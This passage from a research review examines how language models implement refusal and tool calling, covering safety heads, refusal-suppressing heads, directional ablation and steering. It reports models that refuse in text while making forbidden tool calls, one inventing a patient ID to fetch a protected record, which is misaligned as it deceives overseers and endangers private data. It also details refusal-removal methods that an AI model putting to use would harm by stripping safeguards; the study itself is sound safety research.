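They then cut the training data to 0.1%, or two examples, and kept the heads whose probes were still accurate. Zeroing 32 of these safety heads lowered the refusal rate by 15% and hardly changed the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images. Zeroing 32 random heads made the model give irrelevant answers. (According to one sentence in the paper, refusals rise as more safety heads are zeroed, but according to its abstract and main result, they fall.) Zeroing 64 safety heads also lowered the MM-Vet score sharply. A ranking can evidently pick out heads that matter more for refusal than for other things, but the number of such heads is limited, and zeroing heads further down the list damages the model in general.

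Heads that clearly matter for refusal can still do different jobs. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then decline it, and removing either step would reduce refusals. To separate the steps, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, asked the model to give an accepting answer to harmful instructions and a refusing answer to harmless ones, so a model that recognised harm should accept the harmful instructions. They multiplied the output of the safety heads by factors from 0 to 5 and measured how often the model identified harmful instructions correctly.

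| Output of safety heads | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| Unchanged | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Multiplied by 5 | 96.2% | 44.6% |

In Llama-2, removing the heads made the model much worse at recognizing harm, and amplifying them made it better, so they seem mainly to detect harm. In Qwen2.5, removing them didn't affect recognition. Amplifying them made the model do badly at the task, apparently because it refused harmful instructions that the task required it to accept, so these heads seem mainly to produce refusal. If so, Qwen2.5 without them would still recognize harmful requests but comply anyway. Deng and colleagues identified the heads using one type of jailbreak, so other safety heads in the same models could behave differently.

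Quirke's stress test shows how easily a role can be read into a head. It covers arithmetic, dates and similar tasks, not refusal, but the reasoning applies to any claim about what a head does. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

- the model does worse without the head;
- a probe can read the relevant information from the head's output;
- restoring the head's normal output repairs the damage;
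- moving the output into a different prompt carries the proposed function with it.

For calculations with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, a set of five heads passed the first test, and the most important of them passed the third, repairing 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head was carrying general information about its prompt rather than an instruction to add. Across the roughly eight combinations of model and task that got the full test, no head cleanly transferred a computation.

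Most claims about safety heads rest on the first two kinds of evidence. Frank's patching between prompts is closer to the fourth kind, and its effects were small. A head that passes the first two tests may be carrying general context that refusal needs. If so, other behaviour that depends on context may also need that head.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some attention heads work against refusal. Yin and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's internal state, then tracked the probe's score through the chain of thought. In models with poor safety training, the score on harmful requests rose to a plateau about as high as in well-trained models, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. These models apparently detected the harm and were going to refuse until just before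 they answered.

To find the cause, Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through its slice of W_O and ran the probe on each result separately. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed the score down. Setting the strongest 3% to zero made the models refuse more, and harmful answers fell to below 10%. Two of the models had started at about 32% on one benchmark. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found heads with the opposite effect in reasoning models. These heads attend to an empty thinking section and support refusal, and the most influential ones are in the lower layers. Removing them lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did.

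An attention-only edit removes the r component from both the heads that suppress refusal and the heads that support it. If the suppressing heads write more along r, the edit could move the model towards refusal on harmful requests, as in the earlier arithmetic for harmless ones. Whether this happens in a real reasoning model depends on how closely the probe's direction matches r, which Yin and colleagues' head results don't show.

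### Attention compared with MLPs

Many studies of refusal look only at attention heads, partly for convenience. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) justifies leaving out the MLPs by arguing that a head's output is a linear function of what it gathers, so one can trace the refusal direction back through it exactly, while the nonlinear step inside an MLP makes this difficult. That's a fair reason not to trace refusal through an MLP, but one can still measure what the MLP writes by taking a single dot product of its output with r. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) covers both heads and MLPs. It scores each head by what it writes along a refusal direction, and zeroes each MLP in turn to see how much the component along that direction changes.

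Estimates of attention's share differ. Siu and colleagues found that the largest single contributions came from attention, but the blocks they selected accounted for only 50–63% of r. The rest came from many small contributions that their pruning removed. Frank estimated that MLPs supply about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B, or more when the prompts all concern a single topic. That is hard to reconcile with Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs push harder than attention, which also held in Qwen models.

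The choice of prompts might explain Frank's 23%. Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120 politically sensitive prompts. On most of the others, it presumably produced something other than a refusal, so the MLPs that turn detected harm into a refusal may have contributed little. This explanation is untested, but it would fit with attention detecting harm and late MLPs producing the refusal. Missing the late MLPs can't explain the figure, because Frank measured all the way to the output, as Weng and colleagues did.

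A component's contribution to the refusal signal also doesn't reliably predict how much editing it will reduce refusal. In Qwen3-4B, two of the MLPs that Siu and colleagues selected wrote *against* r, yet leaving either one unedited lowered the attack success rate by around 10 percentage points. Direct attribution would predict the opposite, since deleting a negative contribution should increase refusal. In *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*, the practitioner Suiche reports a direct comparison in one model, where editing only attention output projections moved behaviour by about six points and editing only MLP outputs moved it by about 72. If that result is typical, an attention-only edit would often leave a model that still refuses.

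### Does localisation show where to edit?

Editing a component responsible for refusal can fail to remove refusal, as Frank's gate head shows. The gate is as well localised as any component in these studies, and later heads depend on it in all three models, yet suppressing it in Phi-4-mini removed only one refusal in 33. Later stages may receive the same signal by other routes, so suppressing the component that starts the process doesn't necessarily stop it.

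Siu and colleagues had more success with a search that included editing from the start. The resulting sets contained 28–48% of the blocks up to the chosen layer and kept 88–101% of the effect of removing r from the stream directly. In Phi-4-mini, editing only the selected blocks also lowered general test scores much less than editing every block. Breaking ties at random during the search produced different sets, which shared a core of 8 to 12 blocks.

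A head's attribution score along r therefore can't show whether editing its attention output projection will remove refusal. The score also doesn't predict the edit's side effects, which also depend on which parts of the head's output later components use.

### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

Training affects how concentrated refusal is. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their four models to refuse harmful requests while randomly switching off half the attention heads in every layer. Refusal then can't depend on any particular head, since each is off half the time. On harmless requests, they left all the heads on and trained the models to reproduce their original answers.

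After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as Huang and colleagues masked more of the top-ranked heads. General test scores changed little; Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 65.0% to 63.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The models also refused harmless requests about as often as before. However, the trained models had also received extra training on refusals that the original models they were compared with had not, so some of the improvement may come from that and not from switching off heads.

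Zheng and colleagues saw a related pattern in the vision-language model LLaVA. Adding image input to a language model reduced both the number of attention heads with accurate harm probes and the rate at which the model refused malicious prompts. Further safety training raised the refusal rate from 42% to 81% and increased the number of these heads. This is a correlation across a few versions of one model, so the extra heads may be a by-product of the safety training rather than the cause of the additional refusals.

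Spreading refusal over more heads should protect it against the loss of a few heads, but not necessarily against an attention-only edit. The edit acts on every head, so it removes the same total whether one head writes 8 along r or eight heads write 1 each. Training with random head dropout would help against this edit only if it also moved some of the signal into the MLPs or into directions other than r. It might move some into the MLPs, which carry refusal more reliably because they stay on when heads are dropped. Masking heads can't show whether this happened, but comparing what the MLPs write along r before and after training could.

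## Which layers and components carry tool use and other responses to context?

The side effects of an attention-only edit depend on what attention heads do besides producing refusals. Researchers have identified several kinds of head that move information from earlier in a prompt to later positions, and all of them write through the attention output projections. In 2026, researchers also traced what determines whether a model calls a tool and which tool it calls.

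### Heads that bring in context

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. If a prompt mentions "Project Kestrel" and later repeats "Project", an induction head attends to the token after the first "Project" and makes "Kestrel" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented these heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training.

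Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task rather than a particular word. To find them, researchers use prompts that show the task through examples, such as ten pairs of opposites like "hot, cold" followed by the word "tall". They average each head's output over many such prompts, then insert the average into prompts whose answers they have shuffled so the examples no longer show the task. If the model becomes more likely to answer "short", the head's output contained information about the task. A function vector is the sum of the averages from the heads with the largest effect. In most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, adding this vector a third of the way through the network recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

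Yin and Steinhardt also compared function-vector heads with induction heads by removing 1–20% of the heads at a time from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks taught through examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most. Removing induction heads also lowered it, but mainly because some heads are of both kinds. In models above 1 billion parameters, when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

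In models above 345 million parameters, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for a different measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The 2022 work used that measure, which explains much of the disagreement. An agent probably needs both abilities, since it has to follow the examples in its instructions and use a long history.

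Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy specific facts out of long prompts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found them by hiding a sentence in a long document and asking the model to repeat it. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the token the model writes next. About 3–6% of heads copied at least a tenth of the hidden sentence. Masking the 50 heads that copied most brought every model's score on the test below 50, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect.

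The damage extended to more ordinary tasks. In Mistral 7B, masking retrieval heads lowered scores for answering questions about news articles by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another. It also hurt performance when the model reasoned in writing before answering, but barely affected answers given directly from memory. This suggests that agents would suffer too, and the errors would be easy to miss. With its retrieval heads masked, one model wrote a fluent sentence that replaced a sandwich in Dolores Park with a trip to the beach. An agent with the same fault might produce a well-formed tool call with the wrong customer number.

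A fixed list of retrieval heads understates how many heads copy information from the context. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues checked which heads were copying at each token the model wrote. Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads took part at some point. Qwen3-8B used about 20 at a time and 415 of 1,152 overall. Masking 20 of the heads active at each token reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.0 to 0.0, even though other retrieval heads became active in response.

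So many heads are involved that some of those carrying evidence for refusing almost certainly carry other context too. But these head-ablation experiments remove far more than an attention-only edit, which removes only what a head writes along the refusal direction r. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, zeroes a head's result just before the output projection, so the head writes nothing. Such experiments need care even as evidence about whole heads, because intervening at the wrong place in the computation can remove the wrong quantity, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out.

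Retrieval heads also exist before a model learns to refuse. Wu and colleagues found that chat models use largely the same retrieval heads as their base models, with a correlation above 0.8 between the two sets of head scores. So this part of agentic skill doesn't come from the training stage that adds refusal, although that stage could still have used the same heads.

### The decision to call a tool

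Finding the components behind a tool call is difficult because an agent's prompt contains many parts, typically the model's role, descriptions of the tools, a template for formatting calls, and the request itself. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, got around this by changing a single verb. Given a coding task and a tool for writing files, Qwen3-8B called the tool when asked to "save" or "write" a function, but replied in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" or "explore" it. Since a call in this model begins with a special marker, the first token of the reply shows whether the model has decided to call the tool.

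The researchers collected 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb, keeping pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. They used 300 pairs for analysis and held back 200 for testing. They then patched the residual stream by copying its state at one token and layer from the "save" run into the "discuss" run. Patching the verb restored the tool call in early layers, while patching the last token of the prompt restored it in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last token restored the call on 100% of the held-out prompts.

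They then computed a tool-call vector, μ, in the same way as a refusal direction, by averaging the difference between the two runs at layer 24. Adding μ to the stream raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on "save" prompts from 100% to 0%. Before any intervention, the score (logit) of the call marker averaged 32.28 on "save" prompts and 25.11 on "discuss" prompts. Adding μ to the "discuss" prompts raised their average to 32.50, so μ accounts for essentially the whole difference in score.

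Gong and colleagues had selected prompts on which the choice to call a tool depends on a verb, so the vector might not work on other prompts. They tried three other tools (web search, database queries and email), adjusting the vector's length for each, and it switched every decision in both directions. They also tested requests without an instruction to act, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting the original vector suppressed 93.1% of the calls that the model would have made on these requests.

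A harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated service conversations with many turns. The prompts had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the coding vector suppressed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of its text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5% and 0%, respectively. The coding vector clearly has an effect in realistic conversations, but nearly two thirds of the calls remained after it was subtracted, so the decision to call a tool in these conversations must also depend on something else or have a larger margin.

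Gong and colleagues repeated the work in six more models. Patching restored the call on 93.5–100% of prompts in each of the seven models, but results on τ²-Bench varied widely.

| Model | MLP writes relative to attention writes | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1× | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5× | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9× | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | not reported | 88.4% | 7.5% |
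| Qwen3.5-9B | not reported | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.9× | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 7.5× | 95.5% | 45.0% |

The 7.5% figure is surprising because Gong and colleagues built the Qwen3.5-4B vector from τ²-Bench conversations, so it had to generalize less than the vectors built from coding tasks. The effects of adding and removing a tool-call vector evidently aren't equal and opposite, and a model can be much easier to shift in one direction than the other.

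### What writes the decision

In Qwen3-8B, the difference between "save" and "discuss" prompts along μ stays close to zero for the first 15 layers and grows quickly in layers 20 to 23. In those four layers, MLPs supply 77.7% of what the model writes along μ and attention 22.3%. MLPs also supply more than attention in the four other models for which Gong and colleagues report the ratio.

A share of less than a quarter understates attention's role in the decision, because the MLPs at the end of the prompt can't respond to the verb until attention has carried information about it there. This happens very early, as a simple classifier could use the last token's state to tell the two kinds of request apart by layer 1. MLPs about 20 layers later then convert most of that information into a decision. Weng and colleagues' results suggest a similar division of labour between attention and MLPs for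 refusal.

The decision to call a tool also depends on much more than the verb. When Gong and colleagues used neutral verbs such as "consider", the average probability of a call was 0.85. It fell almost to zero when they removed the formatting template, and was close to 1 for every verb when they kept only the template. The tool descriptions made the model more selective, lowering the probability on "discuss" prompts from 0.41 to 0.004. In another test, "Review" led to a call on 4% of prompts when the available tool wrote files, but on 100% when the tool submitted reviews. The model was matching the request to the tool, which it can do only if attention combines information from both.

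The "discuss" prompts suppress an existing tendency to call a tool, which the "save" prompts mostly leave in place. Gong and colleagues broke the MLP outputs into 655,360 features and zeroed the five that most strongly suppressed calling. The call rate on "discuss" prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. They compare this to refusal, in which a compact signal also overrides a strong tendency, but two signals can work in similar ways without sharing a direction.

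Many other components take part. Copying the outputs of 18 selected components from a "save" run into a "discuss" run recovered the full difference in score, but copying those of 18 random components recovered 98% of it. The signal can evidently reach the output by many routes, which should partly protect the decision from a small edit.

### Turning the decision into a call

After layer 24, the model must still turn its decision into the marker that opens a tool call. Gong and colleagues identified three attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, that attend more to the formatting template and less to the role instructions when the model is about to make a call. To test whether these heads were responding to the decision, they added μ at layer 24 on "discuss" prompts. The strongest head's direct contribution to the marker's score rose from 11.13 to 24.43, almost matching its 24.58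 on "save" prompts. Since the prompt hadn't changed, the internal decision was controlling what the head wrote.

These heads don't produce the call alone. Replacing the strongest head's output with its output from the "save" run changed the decision in 4.9% of pairs. Doing the same for a head in layer 25 changed it in 36.9%, although that head contributes almost nothing directly to the marker, and for the MLP in layer 34, in 49.7%. As with refusal, the components that contribute most directly to an outcome aren't necessarily the ones that can change it.

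### Calling a tool and choosing one

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, used another method to find a direction for calling tools. They ranked questions by how likely the model was to start a tool call, then subtracted the average state for the least likely questions from the average for the most likely. In Qwen3-4B, adding a multiple of this direction raised the call rate from 7% to 82%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The effect was most reliable in layers 21 to 24 of 36, which is consistent with the decision forming in the later middle of the network.

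Steering along the direction changed how often the model called a tool much more than which tool it called. All the calls on factual questions still went to the search tool, 99% of those on arithmetic went to the calculator, and 90% of those on string and date problems went to Python. Deciding to call a tool and choosing which one therefore seem at least partly separate. Stronger steering produced malformed calls, and in two other models it produced calls to tools that don't exist, so the separation holds only within limits.

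Chen and colleagues also tested directional ablation. Removing the direction for calling tools raised the call rate from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma-4-E4B. The component along the direction was negative on average in both models, so setting it to zero moved them towards calling. Ablating a refusal direction that overlaps with the decision to call could also raise the call rate.

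In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team that described retrieval heads) studied the choice of tool. They averaged the model's state at the last prompt token over two or three example requests for each tool. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a direction that should switch the model between them. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools on requests left out of the averages. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the target tool's full name in 56–78% of pairs.

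These main tests steered at the last layer, where the direction seems only to raise the score of the target's name. Forcing the name's first token switched more pairs than steering did, and four tools whose names all began with "get" couldn't be switched for one another. But in the middle layers, when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the direction that raises the names' scores, 92–100% of the switches remained in the three models they studied closely. So the model has at least partly chosen a tool well before it writes the name.

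To find which components carry tool use, researchers ran the model on requests for two different tools. They then replaced one component's output in the first tool's run with its output from the second tool's run, and measured how much the first tool's score changed.

| | Strongest head | Strongest MLP | Top five heads | Top five MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.48 | 2.13 | 16.1 | 6.8 |
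| Qwen3 4B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

Attention matters more than MLPs in Gemma, while the two matter about equally in Qwen. A related experiment found a larger role for attention in both models. Swapping the whole attention output of a single middle layer at the last prompt token restored 0.44 of the difference between the two tools' scores in Gemma and 0.41 in Qwen, while swapping the MLP output in the same layer restored only 0.02 and 0.03. The attention output combines every head in the layer, so many weak heads could together account for the effect in Qwen.

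These numbers aren't directly comparable with Gong and colleagues' 77.7% for MLPs in the decision to call. That percentage is a share of what components write along one vector, whereas the swaps measure the effect on the final output. The evidence still suggests that choosing a tool depends on attention more directly than deciding to call one does, but a firm answer would require both measurements on the same model and prompts.

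### What an attention-only edit would affect

In Qwen3-8B, an attention-only edit is likely to have little direct effect on the decision to call a tool. Even if the refusal direction r had a cosine of 0.5 with the tool-call vector, as in the earlier illustration, the edit would remove 0.223 × 25% ≈ 5.6% of the signal.

The edit has more attention outputs to change before and after the decision than during it. Before the decision, attention carries the request, the tool descriptions and earlier results to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs use them. After it, attention heads help turn the decision into a correctly formatted call. The edit changes all of these attention outputs to the extent that they lie along r. In Gemma, it also changes the outputs of the heads that contribute most to choosing a tool.

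If an attention-only edit harms an agent by damaging its use of context, the agent should still call tools about as often as before but make more mistakes about details, such as using an old file name or ignoring a restriction from ten steps earlier. If the agent stopped calling tools altogether, that would suggest the edit had affected the decision to call them, which an edit to the MLPs would be more likely to do.

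The edit probably impairs each act of copying only slightly, because unrelated directions barely overlap in a large model. But small losses add up over a long task. If the edit made an agent misread one detail in 200, an agent that needed 40 details to finish would get all of them right only 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 82% of the time.

### Skills that nobody has located

Researchers have located only some of the abilities that make up agentic skill.

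| Part of the skill | What researchers have found | Likely exposure to an attention-only edit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying details from the prompt | Retrieval heads, 11–36% of all heads in five models | Direct |
| Deciding whether to call a tool | A vector that mostly MLPs write | Small, apart from changes to what the MLPs receive |
| Choosing the tool | Tool vectors, with strong attention heads in Gemma | Varies by model |
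| Opening the call | Late attention heads and MLPs | Partly direct |
| Filling in arguments, planning, recovering from errors | No specific components | Unknown |

Arguments are the closest to being understood, because retrieval heads presumably copy many of the values. But copying alone doesn't determine which value belongs in which field. When Wu and colleagues used steering to switch the tool, some models adjusted the arguments to suit the new one. The models did much the same when the researchers supplied the new tool's name instead of steering, so the adjustment may follow from the name alone. Attempts to control a particular argument's value failed.

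There is only slight evidence about planning. Lin and colleagues found that a model's final hidden state predicts which retrieval heads will be active one or two tokens later, with correlations above 0.9. They describe this as an internal planning mechanism, but planning two tokens ahead is very different from planning a task with twenty steps.

Part of the difficulty is that the usual methods need a small change that flips a single token. The decision to call a tool meets this requirement, but a plan doesn't because a model can carry it out in many different words. Recovery from errors might be easier to study. Researchers could take two identical conversations, change the last tool result from a success to an error in one, and patch states between them to find what makes the model try again. Gong and colleagues stopped at the first token of the call and didn't check whether the model chose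 the right tool, used the right arguments or completed the task correctly. In 20 live airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's choice of tool with the one whose average state was closest to the model's. The success rate changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

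## Does the refusal direction also affect how a model uses tools?

If refusing a request and calling a tool depend on a single decision, changing the refusal direction r should change how often a model calls tools, even though r comes from prompts that involve no tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They measured how often models refuse in chat but act once they have tools, then weakened, restored and strengthened the refusal signal to see how often the models called tools.

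### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

The 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and come in sets of three: a plain chat request, a version that gives the model tools, and a version that adds pressure, such as a claim of special authority. Half the prompts are harmful, such as asking for a patient's full record without an access request. Each field has five tools, and 20 short programs check whether a call does something forbidden, such as switching on an option that returns private data. On benign prompts with tools, these checks flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs.

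| | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Refusal in chat did not reliably predict behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe call. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety instructions reduced unsafe calls after a chat refusal in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

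A model may make few unsafe tool calls because it rarely calls tools, not because it uses them carefully. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had found the same pattern in six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. With a neutral system prompt, the share of conversations without a forbidden tool call ranged from 21% to 80% across models. Among conversations with at least one tool call, the range was only 11–24%. Claude had the best overall score mainly because it made no tool calls in 74% of conversations.

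They also looked for conversations that contained both a refusal and a forbidden call. Even when the system prompt told models to check that an action was authorised, 219 of about 4,500 conversations contained both. Of the conversations in which a model refused in text, the share that also contained a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude with safety instructions to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged tool use. Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the scoring used the model's final message. A model that fetched a private record, realised what it was and declined to reveal it would count as having both refused and made a forbidden call.

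That explanation doesn't work when a model refuses and calls the tool in the same turn, before the tool has returned anything. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each with a single tool that fetched a web page. They found that 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, Gemma declined to retrieve a patient's record and asked for the patient's ID, while calling the tool to request the protected record with an ID it had made up.

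### Is it the tools or the wording?

Gupta and colleagues name specific tools in their tool prompts but never mention tools in their chat prompts. The gap could therefore be due to the wording of the request or to what the model can do.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. They kept the request fixed and changed the setting in stages to separate the effects of an agent prompt, the presence of tools, and an instruction to use them. Without tools, a system prompt describing the model as an autonomous agent made little consistent difference to refusals. Adding tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even though the prompt still asked for an answer in ordinary prose. An explicit instruction to use the tools reduced refusals further,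 for a total drop of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

Making the tools visible accounted for 35–88% of the drop, but the system prompt in that condition also encouraged tool calls. Without this encouragement, the tools alone accounted for 23–62%, so the wording explains only part of the effect. The researchers scored chat answers with a classifier model, but scored the tool conditions by whether the model called the harmful tool. This change in scoring could explain some of the drop when tools appear, but not the further drop after an explicit instruction.

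The gap also appeared in a smaller test on privacy. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of requests to disclose someone's private information when it answered in prose, but only 0.4% when it could send the message with a tool. The gap was much smaller in the two Gemma 4 models, at 8 and 11 percentage points.

### A weaker signal or a higher threshold?

Gupta and colleagues next took r from the chat prompts and measured the component along r just before the model began its reply. On harmful requests, this component was lower with tools than without them in four of the five models. In the fifth, Llama, it barely changed.

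A low refusal signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe call had a lower refusal signal than a randomly chosen case without an unsafe call, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The relationship is fairly strong, but 73–100% of the calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so it is hard to tell whether a low signal predicts unsafe calls specifically or calls in general.

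Gupta and colleagues interpret the drop as suppression of the refusal signal. Rodríguez and colleagues give good reason to doubt this. They also found that the component along a harm direction was lower with tools, but adding tools changes the model's whole state, so almost any direction will show some shift. They compared the shift along the harm direction with shifts along 400 random directions, scaling each by how much activations normally vary along it. In every model the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles, so tools moved the state about as much along this direction as along a typical one.

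The models still seem to represent whether a request is harmful when they have tools. A direction taken from chat prompts separated harmful from benign requests with tools, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But the models responded to this signal differently. Rodríguez and colleagues compared chat and tool prompts that had similar values along the harm direction. In chat, most models refused even requests with low values, but with tools they refused only when the value was much higher. For the third of requests with the lowest values, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools.

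Suppose a request's refusal signal is 5 in chat and 4.5 with tools, and the model refuses above 2 in chat but only above 6 with tools. The model then fails to refuse with tools because the threshold is higher, and raising the signal back to 5 wouldn't make it refuse. This would explain why restoring the signal might fail to prevent most unsafe calls.

The refusal direction can also differ between chat and tool prompts. Gupta and colleagues computed it separately for each and found cosine similarities between the two of 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but only 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama. Rodríguez and colleagues found similarities of 0.22 to 0.71 for harm directions, although two estimates from the same kind of prompt almost always agreed closely.

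By the earlier formula, editing out a refusal direction taken from chat removes a fraction c² of a signal along the tool direction. That fraction is 55–64% in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but about 16% in Command R and 5% in Llama. An edited model could therefore stop refusing in chat but keep much of whatever makes it refuse when using tools.

### Restoring, removing and strengthening the signal

To test whether the weaker signal causes unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching. For each harmful request with tools, they replaced the activation's component along r at one layer with its value from the matching chat prompt.

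| | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

In Qwen, about 150 of 300 prompts led to unsafe tool calls before patching, and patching prevented roughly 36 of them. Gemma's 90% rate is high but is based on only about 40 unsafe calls. When the patched models did call a tool, 80–96% of the calls were still unsafe.

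The figures may be low partly because the researchers patched a late layer. They chose the layer where the harmful and benign averages were furthest apart, which was 81–84% of the way through each model. Gong and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, whether to call a tool was determined about two thirds of the way through. If the same is true of these models, the patch came after much of the decision had been made, and an earlier patch might have prevented more calls.

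They also removed r at every layer, which is the closest of these experiments to abliteration. On harmful requests, the rate of calling any tool fell from 59% to 37% in Qwen and from 74% to 57% in Llama, but rose from 14% to 23% in Command R and from 43% to 47% in Mistral. Gemma stopped calling tools altogether, but its output had become repetitive or meaningless, so its result isn't evidence about how r affects the decision to call tools.

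Removing a refusal direction can make a model call tools less, as happened with Qwen. If Qwen's component along r is normally negative on these prompts, setting it to zero pushes the model towards refusal. That would also explain why Qwen refused more in chat after the ablation. Command R and Mistral refused less in chat and called tools more. The results for these three models fit reasonably well with the idea that the same decision affects both chat refusal and tool calls. Llama's don't, because it refused less in chat but also called tools less.

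Steering is easier to interpret because it always pushes in a known direction. The table compares each unmodified model with the same model under the strongest steering towards refusal that left its output mostly coherent.

| | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Any tool call on benign requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% | 0% → 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% | 3% → 8% |
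| Command R 7B | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% | 3% → 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% | 22% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% | 3% → 41% |

In Mistral, Gemma and Llama, steering removed 82–90% of benign tool calls, which is strong evidence that r can affect tool use even when there's nothing to refuse. In Mistral and Gemma, though, few of the lost calls turned into refusals. Mistral's benign calls fell by 46 points, while its refusals rose by only 5. A single choice between refusing and complying can't easily explain this, unless complying in text and complying with a tool call have different thresholds.

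Strong steering can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to refusal, so it's important to compare it with steering along a random direction. Gupta and colleagues made this comparison for ablation in chat but not for tool calls. Nawal and colleagues made it for tool calls, using a direction taken from written refusals without tools. They steered along it just before each model decided whether to fetch the page. Relative to a random direction, this lowered harmful calls by 71.4 points in Mistral Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes 3 and 5.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised them by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other three models, a ceiling or floor kept the comparison from showing an effect. The direction for refusing in text therefore influences tool calls in some models, but not always in the way one would expect.

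### Whether a model acts or how safely it acts

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly affects whether a model acts, not how safely. Most of the evidence supports this. Patching prevented unsafe calls mainly by preventing tool calls altogether. After ablation, 64–78% of the remaining calls were unsafe, compared with 61–89% before. Cartagena and Teixeira's six models also differed much more in how often they called tools than in how safe their calls were.

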